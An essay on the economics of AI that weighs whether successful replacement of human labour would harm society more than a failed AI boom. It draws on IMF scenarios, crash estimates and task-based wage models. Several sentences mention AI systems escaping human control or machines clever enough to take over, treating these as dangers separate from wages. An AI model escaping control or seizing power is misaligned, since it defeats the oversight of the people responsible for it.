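# Would AI that succeeds at replacing human labour leave society worse off than AI that fails?

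## The claim and what must be settled before testing it

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) could harm an economy by working as its makers intend became widely debated in February 2026, when Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). Citrini had been "bullish" on AI, meaning that it expected the technology to improve and the companies behind it to prosper. It opens the essay by asking what happens if that view keeps being right and this is "actually bearish", meaning bad for markets and the economy. The rest is a fictional memo from June 2028. In it, AI has beaten expectations, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% since October 2026, largely because the people whom firms replaced have cut their spending.

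Citrini credits the idea to its co-author Alap Shah and labels the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the post that launched the piece drew 19 million views in a day. Axios also doubted the scenario, because firms may not be able to cut staff so quickly and Washington might well act if unemployment rose.

Other writers soon drew the same contrast. In April, Jacobin's *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation* (2026) opened with the complaint that critics of AI had mostly worried that the bet on AI would fail, even though its success would force a radical rethinking of how the world economy works. A month later the business writer Bernard Marr (2026), in *What If AI Isn’t A Bubble, But It Still Crashes The Economy?*, asked whether the real danger was AI that "works too well". Marr adds no evidence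 of his own, but Jacobin is a socialist magazine and Marr advises companies, so the worry is not limited to one political camp.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, had already given the reasoning a more careful form. As machines become better substitutes for workers, he argued, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely. The people living on those shares, however, would be badly placed to stop anyone from taking them away, since nobody would need their work. Put together from these sources, the claim in its strongest form runs as follows:

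1. AI does most paid work more cheaply than people do, and employers use it that way.
2. Most households live on pay, so they lose most of their income unless someone passes income on to them.
3. People whose work nobody needs cannot insist on receiving anything, this year or later.
4. A failed attempt destroys investors' money and probably brings a recession, but employers still need workers afterwards, and economies recover from recessions.
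5. So success does more harm than failure.

Each of the first four steps is open to dispute. For example, displaced workers may find new work, and people without jobs still have votes. Step 4 matters more than it seems to, because it makes the argument depend on how long the losses last. A recession that took 10% off everyone's income for three years would cost 30% of one year's income. A permanent loss of 2% would overtake that after fifteen years. A defender of the claim therefore has to show that the damage from success lasts, but not that it is worse than a crash in any single year. Nobody has yet lived in an economy where this could be checked.

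The underlying worry is two centuries old. David Ricardo long supposed that machinery benefits every class once displaced workers have moved to other employment. In a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he retracted this view and argued that replacing labour with machines often injures labourers badly. He also gave the case of a farmer with a hundred men who would earn more by feeding horses the food that supports fifty of them. John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, though he thought such unemployment was a passing phase on the way to much shorter working hours. Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that human labour would lose its place in production as horses had lost theirs on farms, where tractors replaced them all. The simplest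 version of that forecast has not come true. US unemployment was above 10% when Leontief published an essay on the subject in September 1982, but according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), it later spent several periods at 5.5% or lower, and the harm appeared instead as dislocation and unequal wages.

### What counts as success and as failure

Here, successful deployment means that AI does most of the work people are now paid for, more cheaply than they do, and that employers use it to replace them. Failed deployment means that AI does not replace labour profitably, so most jobs stay and investors write off much of their money. Many outcomes fit neither definition, such as AI that makes staff faster and earns its makers a decent return without replacing many people.

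Failure in this sense is also different from a stock-market crash. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) noted that China's index of AI and technology shares had already fallen 40% while Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market. Investors there seem to have doubted the profits rather than the technology. Citrini's story also includes a crash, even though its AI works superbly. Since a crash can accompany either success or failure, counting all its damage against failure makes success look better than it is. Only the losses that come from the technology not paying off are peculiar to failure. Baker expects that in a bust, investment in data centres would nearly stop and the spending encouraged by rising share prices would disappear.

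Success also means that AI does what the people deploying it want. An AI system that escapes human control is a separate danger, and a reader's view of how likely it is does not settle anything about wages. The economist David Friedman separates the two. He first discusses job loss, and the extreme case in which machines do everything, assuming that AI remains a tool with human owners. He then turns to machines clever enough to take over. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks. He explores the risk that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and allows that AI might equally bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

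### Worse than what?

People who say that successful AI would be "worse" may mean worse than failure, worse than today, or worse than the same success under better management. It seems reasonable to suppose that failure would leave society somewhat poorer than it is now and that well-managed success would leave it richer. Suppose today scores 100, failure 95 and well-managed success 150. If unmanaged success scores 120, it is worse only than well-managed success. If it scores 97, it is also worse than today but still better than failure. It is worse than all three only if it scores below 95. The claim that success would be worse than failure is therefore the strongest of the three, and evidence for either of the others does not establish it.

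Most of the writing that people cite for the claim addresses the other claims. Citrini compares its imagined slump with the economy of 2026, not with a failed deployment. Brynjolfsson compares automation, which replaces people, with augmentation, which lets them do things they could not do before. He thinks both can be enormously beneficial, but argues that augmentation creates more value and leaves workers with the power to claim some of it, while technologists, managers and policy-makers have excessive incentives to automate.

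To show why automation alone yields less, he imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do every job of his day, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and all the clay pots they wanted, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then comes from goods that did not yet exist. His modern example is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of just putting robots at the tills.

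*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the distinction between automating and augmenting is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. It also questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on engineers choosing the right kind of machine. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a better-managed success, which could consist of taxes, wider ownership or democratic control over the technology, whatever the machines are like.

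### Whose welfare, and when

Ricardo's example shows how a machine can reduce an owner's demand for labour without reducing his income. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 goes on wages. In a year his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. The next year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. He is as rich as before and still takes his £2,000, but that leaves only £5,500 for the following year's wages, less than half the original £13,000.

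Ricardo qualified this argument. He wrote that he had assumed a sudden invention, whereas real inventions come gradually. He also argued that the owners' savings would in time create new demand for labour, and that a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad.

Cheaper goods complicate the picture further. Friedman remarks that moving to a job at half the pay is no hardship if everything one buys now costs a quarter of what it did. True enough, but the pay may fall years before the prices. Suppose that success doubles national output over time, halves typical pay within a few years and brings prices down to a quarter only much later, while failure means a recession and then a recovery to something like today's economy. The verdict then depends on whom one counts and when:

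| Whose welfare counts | In the transition | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income added together | Success is better: output is already growing | Success is better: output has doubled |
| The median household, with as many richer as poorer | Success is worse: pay falls before prices do | Success is better: pay buys twice as much |
| The worst off, who own nothing and find no work | Unclear: a recession costs jobs too | Success is worse, unless someone provides them with an income |

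Different numbers would change these results. If prices fell only a little, the median household would be worse off in both periods, and if laid-off workers cut their spending enough to reduce output, even the total could fall. Society can also be worse off in ways that income doesn't measure. Brynjolfsson says alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse often follow when people lose the chance to earn. These problems harm their neighbours too.

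Labour productivity, which AI enthusiasts like to quote, is of little help here. It is output divided by the number of workers or the hours they work. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, noted how peculiar this measure becomes when applied to the replacement of horses by tractors. Harvest per horse rises steeply as the horses disappear, but the horses are no better off.

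### Three terms and three households

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. A nurse and a bus driver who together receive $97,000 a year from their jobs and $3,000 from interest and dividends get 97% of their income from labour. The national figure is far lower because some households own a great deal. Citrini puts the US labour share at 56% in 2024 and 46% in its imagined 2028. If national income stayed the same and the couple's pay fell in proportion to the labour share, their $97,000 would become about $80,000. If national income grew by 22%, workers as a group would earn as much as before. Pay can therefore hold steady or even rise while the labour share falls, depending on how fast national income grows.

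Capital income is income from owning things, such as profits, dividends, rent and interest. A retired couple who live on $30,000 in rent from a flat and $20,000 in dividends have no wage to lose. Their dividends may rise as companies' wage bills shrink, but their rent is less safe because their tenant could be laid off. Many working households also own assets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans reported owning stocks. These households would lose money if AI's failure caused a crash, but most of them own too little to replace their wages if AI succeeds and takes their jobs. The nurse and the bus driver's $3,000 of capital income would have to grow more than thirtyfold to replace their pay.

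The propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. If a cleaner would spend $900 of an extra $1,000 and a wealthy investor would spend $200, their propensities are 0.9 and 0.2. Moving $1,000 of income from the cleaner to the investor then reduces total spending by $700, unless the investor's savings pay for something else, such as a new data centre.

### The questions in order

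A reader who wants to judge the claim has to answer these questions:

1. What would a failed deployment cost, who would pay, and how long would the damage last?
2. What happens to wages when machines can do most tasks, and what could hold them up?
3. Would competing firms lay off more people than is good even for the firms themselves?
4. Could the economy slump for lack of spending while AI succeeds?
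5. How much income would owners have to share to leave everyone else no worse off?
6. Would people whom nobody needs for work keep enough political power to secure that share?
7. What happened to workers and their towns in earlier waves of job loss?
8. Do the figures on jobs, pay and output for 2025 and 2026 point towards success, failure or something in between?
9. Under which conditions, then, would success be worse than failure, and for whom?

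## Estimating what a failed deployment would cost

If AI deployment failed, share prices, investment and household spending would drop for some years, and the extra output and better medicine that AI might have brought would come late or not at all. Economists can estimate the damage from a crash fairly well by studying earlier ones. The lost or delayed benefits are probably worth more, but even estimates from the same institution differ by a factor of five.

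### Three scenarios from the IMF

In its central forecast, or baseline, of October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and the US economy to grow 2.3% in each year. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the forecasters already assumed the boom in demand for AI would moderate.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) compares alternative scenarios with that baseline, three of which concern AI. Ge Weier (2026) summarised the AI scenarios' assumptions and results in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Total factor productivity, in the first row, is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

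| Scenario | What happens to AI | Output compared with the baseline | Prices and interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | Firms adopt AI faster, which raises total factor productivity by 0.8% over ten years, two-thirds of it in the first five | World 0.6% higher by 2029, almost 1% higher in the long run | Inflation stays mild |
| Capacity bottlenecks | Spending continues, but Asian hardware makers cannot keep up and the productivity gains come late | World 0.2% higher by 2029 | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the central bank's interest rate about 0.7 points higher |
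| Market correction | The productivity gains do not come on schedule, US shares fall 20% and borrowing becomes harder | By 2028, world 1.1% lower, US 1.8% lower, Asian suppliers 1.7% lower | |

An economy 1.8% below its baseline may still have grown. At the growth rate the IMF expects, the United States adds 1.8% to its output in about nine months, so the market correction would leave it about nine months behind its baseline in 2028. The world would be about four months behind. In a US economy of about $32 trillion, a 1.8% loss is about $575 billion a year, or a little over $4,000 per household. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the collapse in Citrini's story.

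Ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, gives a different figure, reporting that a crash could cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. That figure measures growth in one year, while the 1.1% measures the level of output. A 1.3-point drop in 2028 growth alone would leave output 1.1% below the baseline only if output had been slightly above it in 2027, which would require the boom to last another year before the crash. The 1.1% is safer to use, because the IMF's own chart of the scenarios plots the level of GDP, and Deniz Igan, who heads its work on the world economy, gives that figure in Ge's interview. As Ifeng notes, the IMF also insists that the scenario is not a forecast, and it does not say which of the three is most likely.

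A year earlier the IMF had modelled a milder setback. In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), it recalled that a "moderate correction" in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4%. It added that the damage could be much greater if investment in technology fell sharply and workers and capital had to move elsewhere. The later exercise describes a larger loss, though the two are not strictly comparable.

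Not all of the 1.1% comes from AI failing to replace labour profitably. The IMF mentions other events that might shake confidence, such as AI programs escaping control or attackers using them for a devastating cyberattack, which could happen even if AI works very well.

### Why lost wealth is not lost output

Much larger sums appear in the press. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, who had been the IMF's second-in-command until that summer, estimated in The Economist that if share prices fell as far as they did when internet companies' shares collapsed in the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002, American households would lose more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Together, these losses would exceed what the United States produces in a year.

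But a share is a claim on future profits. Suppose a data-centre company is worth $100 billion on Monday and $60 billion on Friday because investors now expect lower profits. Its owners are $40 billion poorer, but the buildings, chips and staff are still there, and the company produced as much that week as the week before. Anyone who sold on Monday keeps the money. A 25-year-old who starts saving for retirement on Friday gets more shares for each dollar.

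Output falls when people respond to the loss. Households that feel poorer put off buying cars, companies cancel projects, and lenders become more careful. Gopinath estimated that the crash in her scenario would take 3.5 percentage points off the growth of US consumer spending and about two points off the growth of GDP, before counting any fall in investment. Americans spend about $20 trillion a year, so 3.5% of that is $700 billion, or between three and four cents for every dollar of wealth lost. Her crash is far deeper than the IMF's 20% fall in share prices, yet the two estimates of lost US output are close. This must be partly because the IMF's figure also includes weaker investment and tighter credit.

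Another check on the IMF's figure is how much the boom has added to GDP so far. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, and that rising share prices bring the gain to about 0.6%. Jiemian's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元* (2026), citing the IMF's annual report, puts the contribution of AI-related investment to US growth in 2025 at about half a percentage point, somewhat higher than Furman's 0.3%. If the whole boom were reversed, the direct loss on Furman's figures would be 0.6%, a third of the 1.8% in the IMF's scenario. The rest would have to come from fear, tighter credit and share prices falling below their level before the boom.

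The longer the boom lasts, the more investment is at risk. Ifeng also reports an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways, the electricity grid or the internet took. A crash in 2030 could therefore do considerably more harm than the one the IMF modelled.

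### Who would bear the losses

Most of the losses would fall on the rich. Most Americans own some stock, but the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts show that the richest 10% of households hold close to 90% of it and the poorer half about 1%. If households lost wealth in proportion to the stock they own, the poorer half would lose about $200 billion of Gopinath's $20 trillion, or around $3,000 per household.

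The people who own the most would not necessarily suffer the most hardship. A retired executive who loses a million dollars may only eat out less often, but the waiter who used to serve her may lose his job as a result. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险* (Hou Xintong, 2026) reports that the IMF thinks households are unlikely to set off a financial crisis, since their debts have fallen and their wealth has grown, but that a drop in share or house prices could curb spending and hurt poorer households disproportionately.

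Debt spreads the losses beyond shareholders. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), notes the growing borrowing of the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Microsoft that run the largest data centres. Their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years. Pension funds and insurers are large buyers of such bonds, so people who have never bought an AI company's shares may depend on the company repaying its debts.

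Some cloud companies also invest in developers of AI models that promise to spend the money on those companies' data centres. If a developer's sales disappoint, the cloud company loses the value of its stake and the revenue it was counting on, and still owes whatever it borrowed to build. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reviewed fourteen such deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

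It is less clear whether a failure on this scale would bring down banks. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. But Hou explains that the test combines a fall in AI shares with an energy shock and rising bond yields, and that banks overall came through it. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, told reporters that the hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. A stronger reason for concern is that governments are now less able to help. Vamvakidis and Wu note that high public debt, rising inflation and higher borrowing costs would limit any rescue.

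A failed deployment would also hurt workers abroad. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to Ifeng, as Asian manufacturers benefited from demand for AI hardware. The United States and China account for over three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so production lines in South Korea could close if Californian companies stopped building AI infrastructure.

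Share prices in autumn 2026 offer a small test of all this. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

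Falling prices do make AI harder to finance, and this link in the IMF's chain was visible even before November. In mid-October the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell along with chip shares, and two Australian data-centre companies put off selling shares to the public. The link from finance to jobs and output remains untested. Chip shares fell steeply, but the Nasdaq fell about 12%, well short of the 20% drop in US shares in the IMF's scenario, and all of this is too recent to appear in GDP figures. Investors had not given up on the technology, either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and by 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

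### What society would forgo

The IMF's strong-returns scenario gives a low estimate of the benefits lost if AI fails: 0.6% of world output by 2029 and almost 1% in the long run. Georgieva is far more hopeful and thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, that would make the economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be.

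She published this two days after the *World Economic Outlook*, and her 5% is five times the long-run gain in its most favourable AI scenario. Some of the gap may arise because the scenario measures gains beyond a baseline that probably includes some benefit from AI, while Georgieva may have been comparing against a world without AI. Other forecasters disagree just as widely. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes estimates that range from modest to transformative gains.

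Even so, these forgone gains can be roughly compared with the cost of a crash. If the correction leaves world output 0.5% below the baseline in 2027 and 1.1% below in 2028, and the gap then closes steadily by 2032, the yearly shortfalls add up to about 3% of one year's output. Over ten years, the gains in the strong-returns scenario would add up to about 7% of one year's output, and Georgieva's to about 28%. If the 1.1% gap never closed, the crash would cost about 10% of one year's output over the decade, more than the strong-returns gain but still much less than Georgieva's. The forgone gains are therefore larger than the cost of the crash in three of these four comparisons.

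GDP also misses much of what people would value. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and there was no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be chance. In earlier results from the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

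Not all of this should be counted as a loss from failure, though. The screening system already exists, it works alongside radiologists, and hospitals can go on using it even if AI never replaces most paid work. A bust would put at risk medicine that depends on more capable and more expensive systems, such as AI that finds new drugs largely by itself, and nobody has trial numbers for those systems.

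### Is the bubble the real danger?

Some economists think the danger to prepare for is that AI fails, and that worrying about its success is a distraction. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), Servaas Storm of Delft University of Technology argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had already peaked. He expected more chips and data centres to bring rapidly shrinking returns and not to produce AI with general human abilities. He concluded that the US economy depended on a speculative bubble that was about to burst. If Storm is right, there is little reason to worry about AI taking everyone's job.

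Others share his concern about the bubble but not his view of the technology. Nouriel Roubini (2026), in *全球经济何以如此有韧性*, sees signs of a bubble and thinks that its bursting would reduce consumption, cause trouble in credit markets and weaken the confidence of investors and households, but he still considers a favourable outcome more likely. Ifeng reports that Georgieva worries investors may pull out before the gains arrive, because people tend to expect too much of a new technology early on and too little later.

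Progress in 2026 contradicts Storm's premise that the models had peaked. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Models reached 94% by September. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1991. The returns to further work have not visibly shrunk either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

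His doubts about the money have held up better. Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, which is rapid growth, but Jiemian reports that private AI investment worldwide may pass $2 trillion this year. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, but investors still need much more revenue. Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large".

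A failed deployment would therefore probably differ from the one Storm described. The models would be very capable, but competition might push their prices below the cost of building and running them, or employers might find them too unreliable to replace staff. Firms could also replace workers with AI that barely lowers their costs. Economists call this so-so automation, and both workers and investors would lose from it.

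### A permanent loss or a delay

The value of the forgone benefits depends heavily on whether they are lost permanently or only delayed. Suppose AI would eventually raise output by 5%, and a bust delays this gain by five years. Every stage of the gain then arrives five years late, so society loses five years of the full 5%, or about 25% of one year's output in total, and nothing after that. If the gain never arrives, the loss passes 25% within ten years and continues to grow by 5% of output every year. With the IMF's smaller long-run gain of 1%, a five-year delay costs about 5% of one year's output.

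The dot-com crash at most delayed the spread of the internet. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) lists what the AI boom has in common with the late 1990s: soaring valuations, heavy investment and households spending their stock-market gains. When the dot-com boom ended, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value and took about fifteen years to recover, so investors who bought at the top lost heavily. The US recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, but employment did not return to its earlier peak until 2005. Meanwhile, people kept connecting to the internet, and later companies used the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecoms firms had laid.

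Fibre-optic cable can carry data for decades, but an AI chip is out of date within a few years, so buyers of a bankrupt data centre would get a building, a power connection and ageing equipment. Researchers would still know how to train the models, however, and anyone can already download many of them and run them without the original developer. A financial crash in 2027 seems unlikely to erase that knowledge or those models. A permanent loss would need some other cause, such as a ban or a real limit on what AI can do in ordinary workplaces.

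If failure only postpones the benefits of AI, it does much less damage than a permanent loss of them would, which strengthens the case that success is worse. But a delay also postpones, rather than prevents, the harm that successful AI might do to workers, which weakens that case. An accountant whom AI would have replaced in 2030 might keep her job until 2035 and then lose it anyway. Failure would have given her five more years of pay, and given the government five years in which it could prepare.

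### The size of success that the claim requires

On the IMF's figures, the world economy does much better if AI succeeds than if it fails. World output is 1.1% below the baseline in 2028 if AI disappoints, and 0.6% above it in 2029 if AI delivers. With Georgieva's figure of half a percentage point of extra growth a year, the gap grows much wider. Even if bottlenecks raise inflation and interest rates for a while, the world is slightly richer by 2029.

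But in Ge's summary, the IMF's success scenarios depend on productivity, investment, prices and interest rates, and none includes mass replacement of workers. Georgieva acknowledges this possibility, writing that AI may "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base", but she expects a much milder outcome. She calls the net effect on jobs positive, while admitting that many of the new jobs will be in low-paying services (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*).

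A rule of thumb shows how far the scenarios are from successful deployment. When a technology makes part of production cheaper, the productivity gain is roughly the share of total costs affected multiplied by the proportion saved. Citrini puts the US labour share at 56%. If AI halves the cost of the work it does, a productivity gain of 0.8%, as in the strong-returns scenario, requires AI to do only about 3% of paid work (0.56 × 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 0.008). Georgieva's 5% gain would require about 18%. In a successful deployment, AI would do more than half of all paid work, which on the same assumptions would raise productivity by at least 14%.

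The rule is crude for changes this large, and AI that helps people work faster could produce the same gains without replacing anyone. Still, successful deployment would be more than fifteen times as large as the IMF's best case. The IMF's figures are good evidence that moderately useful AI would be better than a bust, but they cannot show whether a bust would be worse than an economy that produces 14% more and no longer needs most of its workers.

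## Working out what replacement does to wages

The claim depends on the assumption that pay collapses once AI can do most paid work more cheaply than people. Economic theory only partly supports this. In most models, the average wage rises while machines take over a moderate share of the work, falls when they take over most of it, and recovers if firms can build enough new machines. Once AI can do everything, nobody can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

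### A worked example

Economists often analyse automation with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model, which treats production as a list of tasks. To settle an insurance claim, for example, someone has to take the call, check the policy, inspect the damage and approve the payment. New technology lets machines do a larger share of these tasks. The people who used to do them compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper and the economy grows, so employers want more of the remaining tasks done, which pushes pay up (the productivity effect). Restrepo later surveyed the empirical research and found wide qualitative support for the model, including its displacement effects.

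*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a version simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are k machines for every worker, machines can do a share J of the tasks, and one machine does as much as one worker in those tasks. If firms spread the machines evenly over those tasks and the workers evenly over the rest, output per worker is (k/J)^J × (1/(1 − J))^(1 − J). Buyers spend the same amount on every task, so workers receive the fraction 1 − J of all income. The wage is therefore 1 − J times output per worker, which simplifies to [k(1 − J)/J]^J.

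The table shows the results for ten machines per worker, with output measured so that a worker without machines produces 1.

| Share of tasks done by machines (J) | Output per worker | Workers' share of income | Wage | Cost of using a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 4.9 | 60% | 2.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 40% | 3.12 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 20% | 2.08 | 0.83 |
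| 0.91 | 11.0 | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When J, the share of tasks that machines do, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, workers' share of income falls by a third, but output rises by almost 60%, so the wage rises by 6%. When J rises from 0.6 to 0.8, workers' share halves while output rises by only a third, so the wage falls by a third. The wage peaks at about 3.18, when machines do 54% of the tasks.

Firms stop automating when machines do 0.91 (exactly ten elevenths) of tasks, even if AI could do more. At 0.8, a worker costs 2.08 and a machine 0.83, so replacing the worker saves money. But each task that machines take over makes machines scarcer, which raises their price, and leaves more workers competing for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. At ten elevenths, both cost 1, so replacing a worker no longer saves money. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) shows that this stopping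 point, k/(1 + k), depends only on k, the number of machines per worker. Everyone in this economy still has a job, at about a third of peak pay. If a minimum wage kept pay above 1, some people would be unemployed instead.

A very rough version of the example for the United States starts with Citrini's figure of 56% for the labour share, which corresponds to J = 0.44. If AI took over half of the work that people are now paid for, J would rise to 0.72. With ten machines per worker, output per worker would then rise by 74% and the wage would fall by 13%. Ten is an arbitrary number, though. The wage would fall by 29% with five machines per worker and rise by 5% with twenty. So a deployment that only just counts as successful might lower average pay a good deal or raise it slightly. The very large falls come later, when machines do nearly all the work.

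### Evidence that automation has raised pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that rich countries are still at the stage where automation raises wages. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual labour share is above that level, more automation raises the average wage.

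To find out whether it is, they fitted a standard production function to US data for 1954 to 2019 and to data for eleven other industrialised countries from 1995 onwards. They estimate that the labour share in all twelve countries is still above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, cutting it by a hundredth, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They conclude that the falling labour share produced about 16% of the growth in real US wages over that period. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

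I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

The formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros. The United States has a few hundred dollars of capital per hour worked in a year. The logarithm of that is between five and six, which is large enough to make the estimated effect of automation on wages positive. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would make the logarithm negative and reverse the sign of the formula's main term, but a real effect cannot depend on the unit of measurement. The worked example avoids the problem by counting capital in machines that each do one worker's job, but nobody has measured a whole economy's capital that way.

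Autor and Kausik also assume competition. They expect wages to fall too if the labour share falls because a few companies have gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay. Their result concerns the average wage, which can rise while many people's pay falls.

Autor and Kausik estimate which way wages move when the labour share is near the levels countries have had so far, which are far from those in an economy where AI does most of the work. So even if their estimates are right, they do not cover full replacement. When the labour share is zero, the wage is zero, however much each hour of work produces. At some point between today's labour share and zero, further falls must therefore start to reduce pay. In the worked example, this happens at a labour share of 46%.

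### AI that is only just good enough

Automation raises pay only if it saves enough money. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people in a call centre at $40,000 each, or $4 million in all. Replacing them all with a chatbot that costs $3.9 million would save $100,000, enough to pay for two or three jobs elsewhere at the same wage. This is an example of so-so automation. A chatbot that costs $400,000 would save $3.6 million, enough for 90 jobs.

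Acemoglu thinks so-so technologies are especially bad for workers. He told MIT Sloan that replacing people with productive machines can be painful, but "at least they deliver value", which so-so technologies do not. His example is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later called the attempt a mistake.

This counts against the claim that successful AI is the greater danger. If Acemoglu is right, workers have most to fear from AI that is barely worth buying, and they would be better off if it were either much better or so bad that firms didn't buy it. It also weakens the claim's assumption that employers will need their workers again if AI fails, because AI could disappoint investors and still be cheap enough for a company to keep its call centre closed.

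But the argument weakens as automation spreads. In the worked example, with the number of machines fixed, automating one more task raises the wage only if a worker costs more than e^(1/(1 − J)) times as much as a machine, where e is about 2.72 and J is the share of tasks machines already do. The worker has to cost 5.3 times as much when machines do 40% of the tasks, 12 times as much at 60%, and 148 times as much at 80%. At 80%, then, even a machine that does the task for a fiftieth of the worker's cost lowers the wage.

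Acemoglu does not expect AI to get that far soon. He explains his estimate that AI will replace at most 5% of human work within ten years in *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of an essay he published in July. He reckoned that simple office and cognitive tasks make up about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would fully automate about a quarter of those in a decade. He admits that AI models have since improved much faster than he expected, but he still sees few applications that could transform production.

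The economics writer Noah Smith objects that Acemoglu leaves out the new tasks that technology creates for people. In Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, he gives the example of electricity. Factory owners gained little from merely swapping steam engines for electric motors. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around electricity, which also created work in operating machine tools, quality control and production planning. In the task model, new tasks for people lower J and so counteract displacement.

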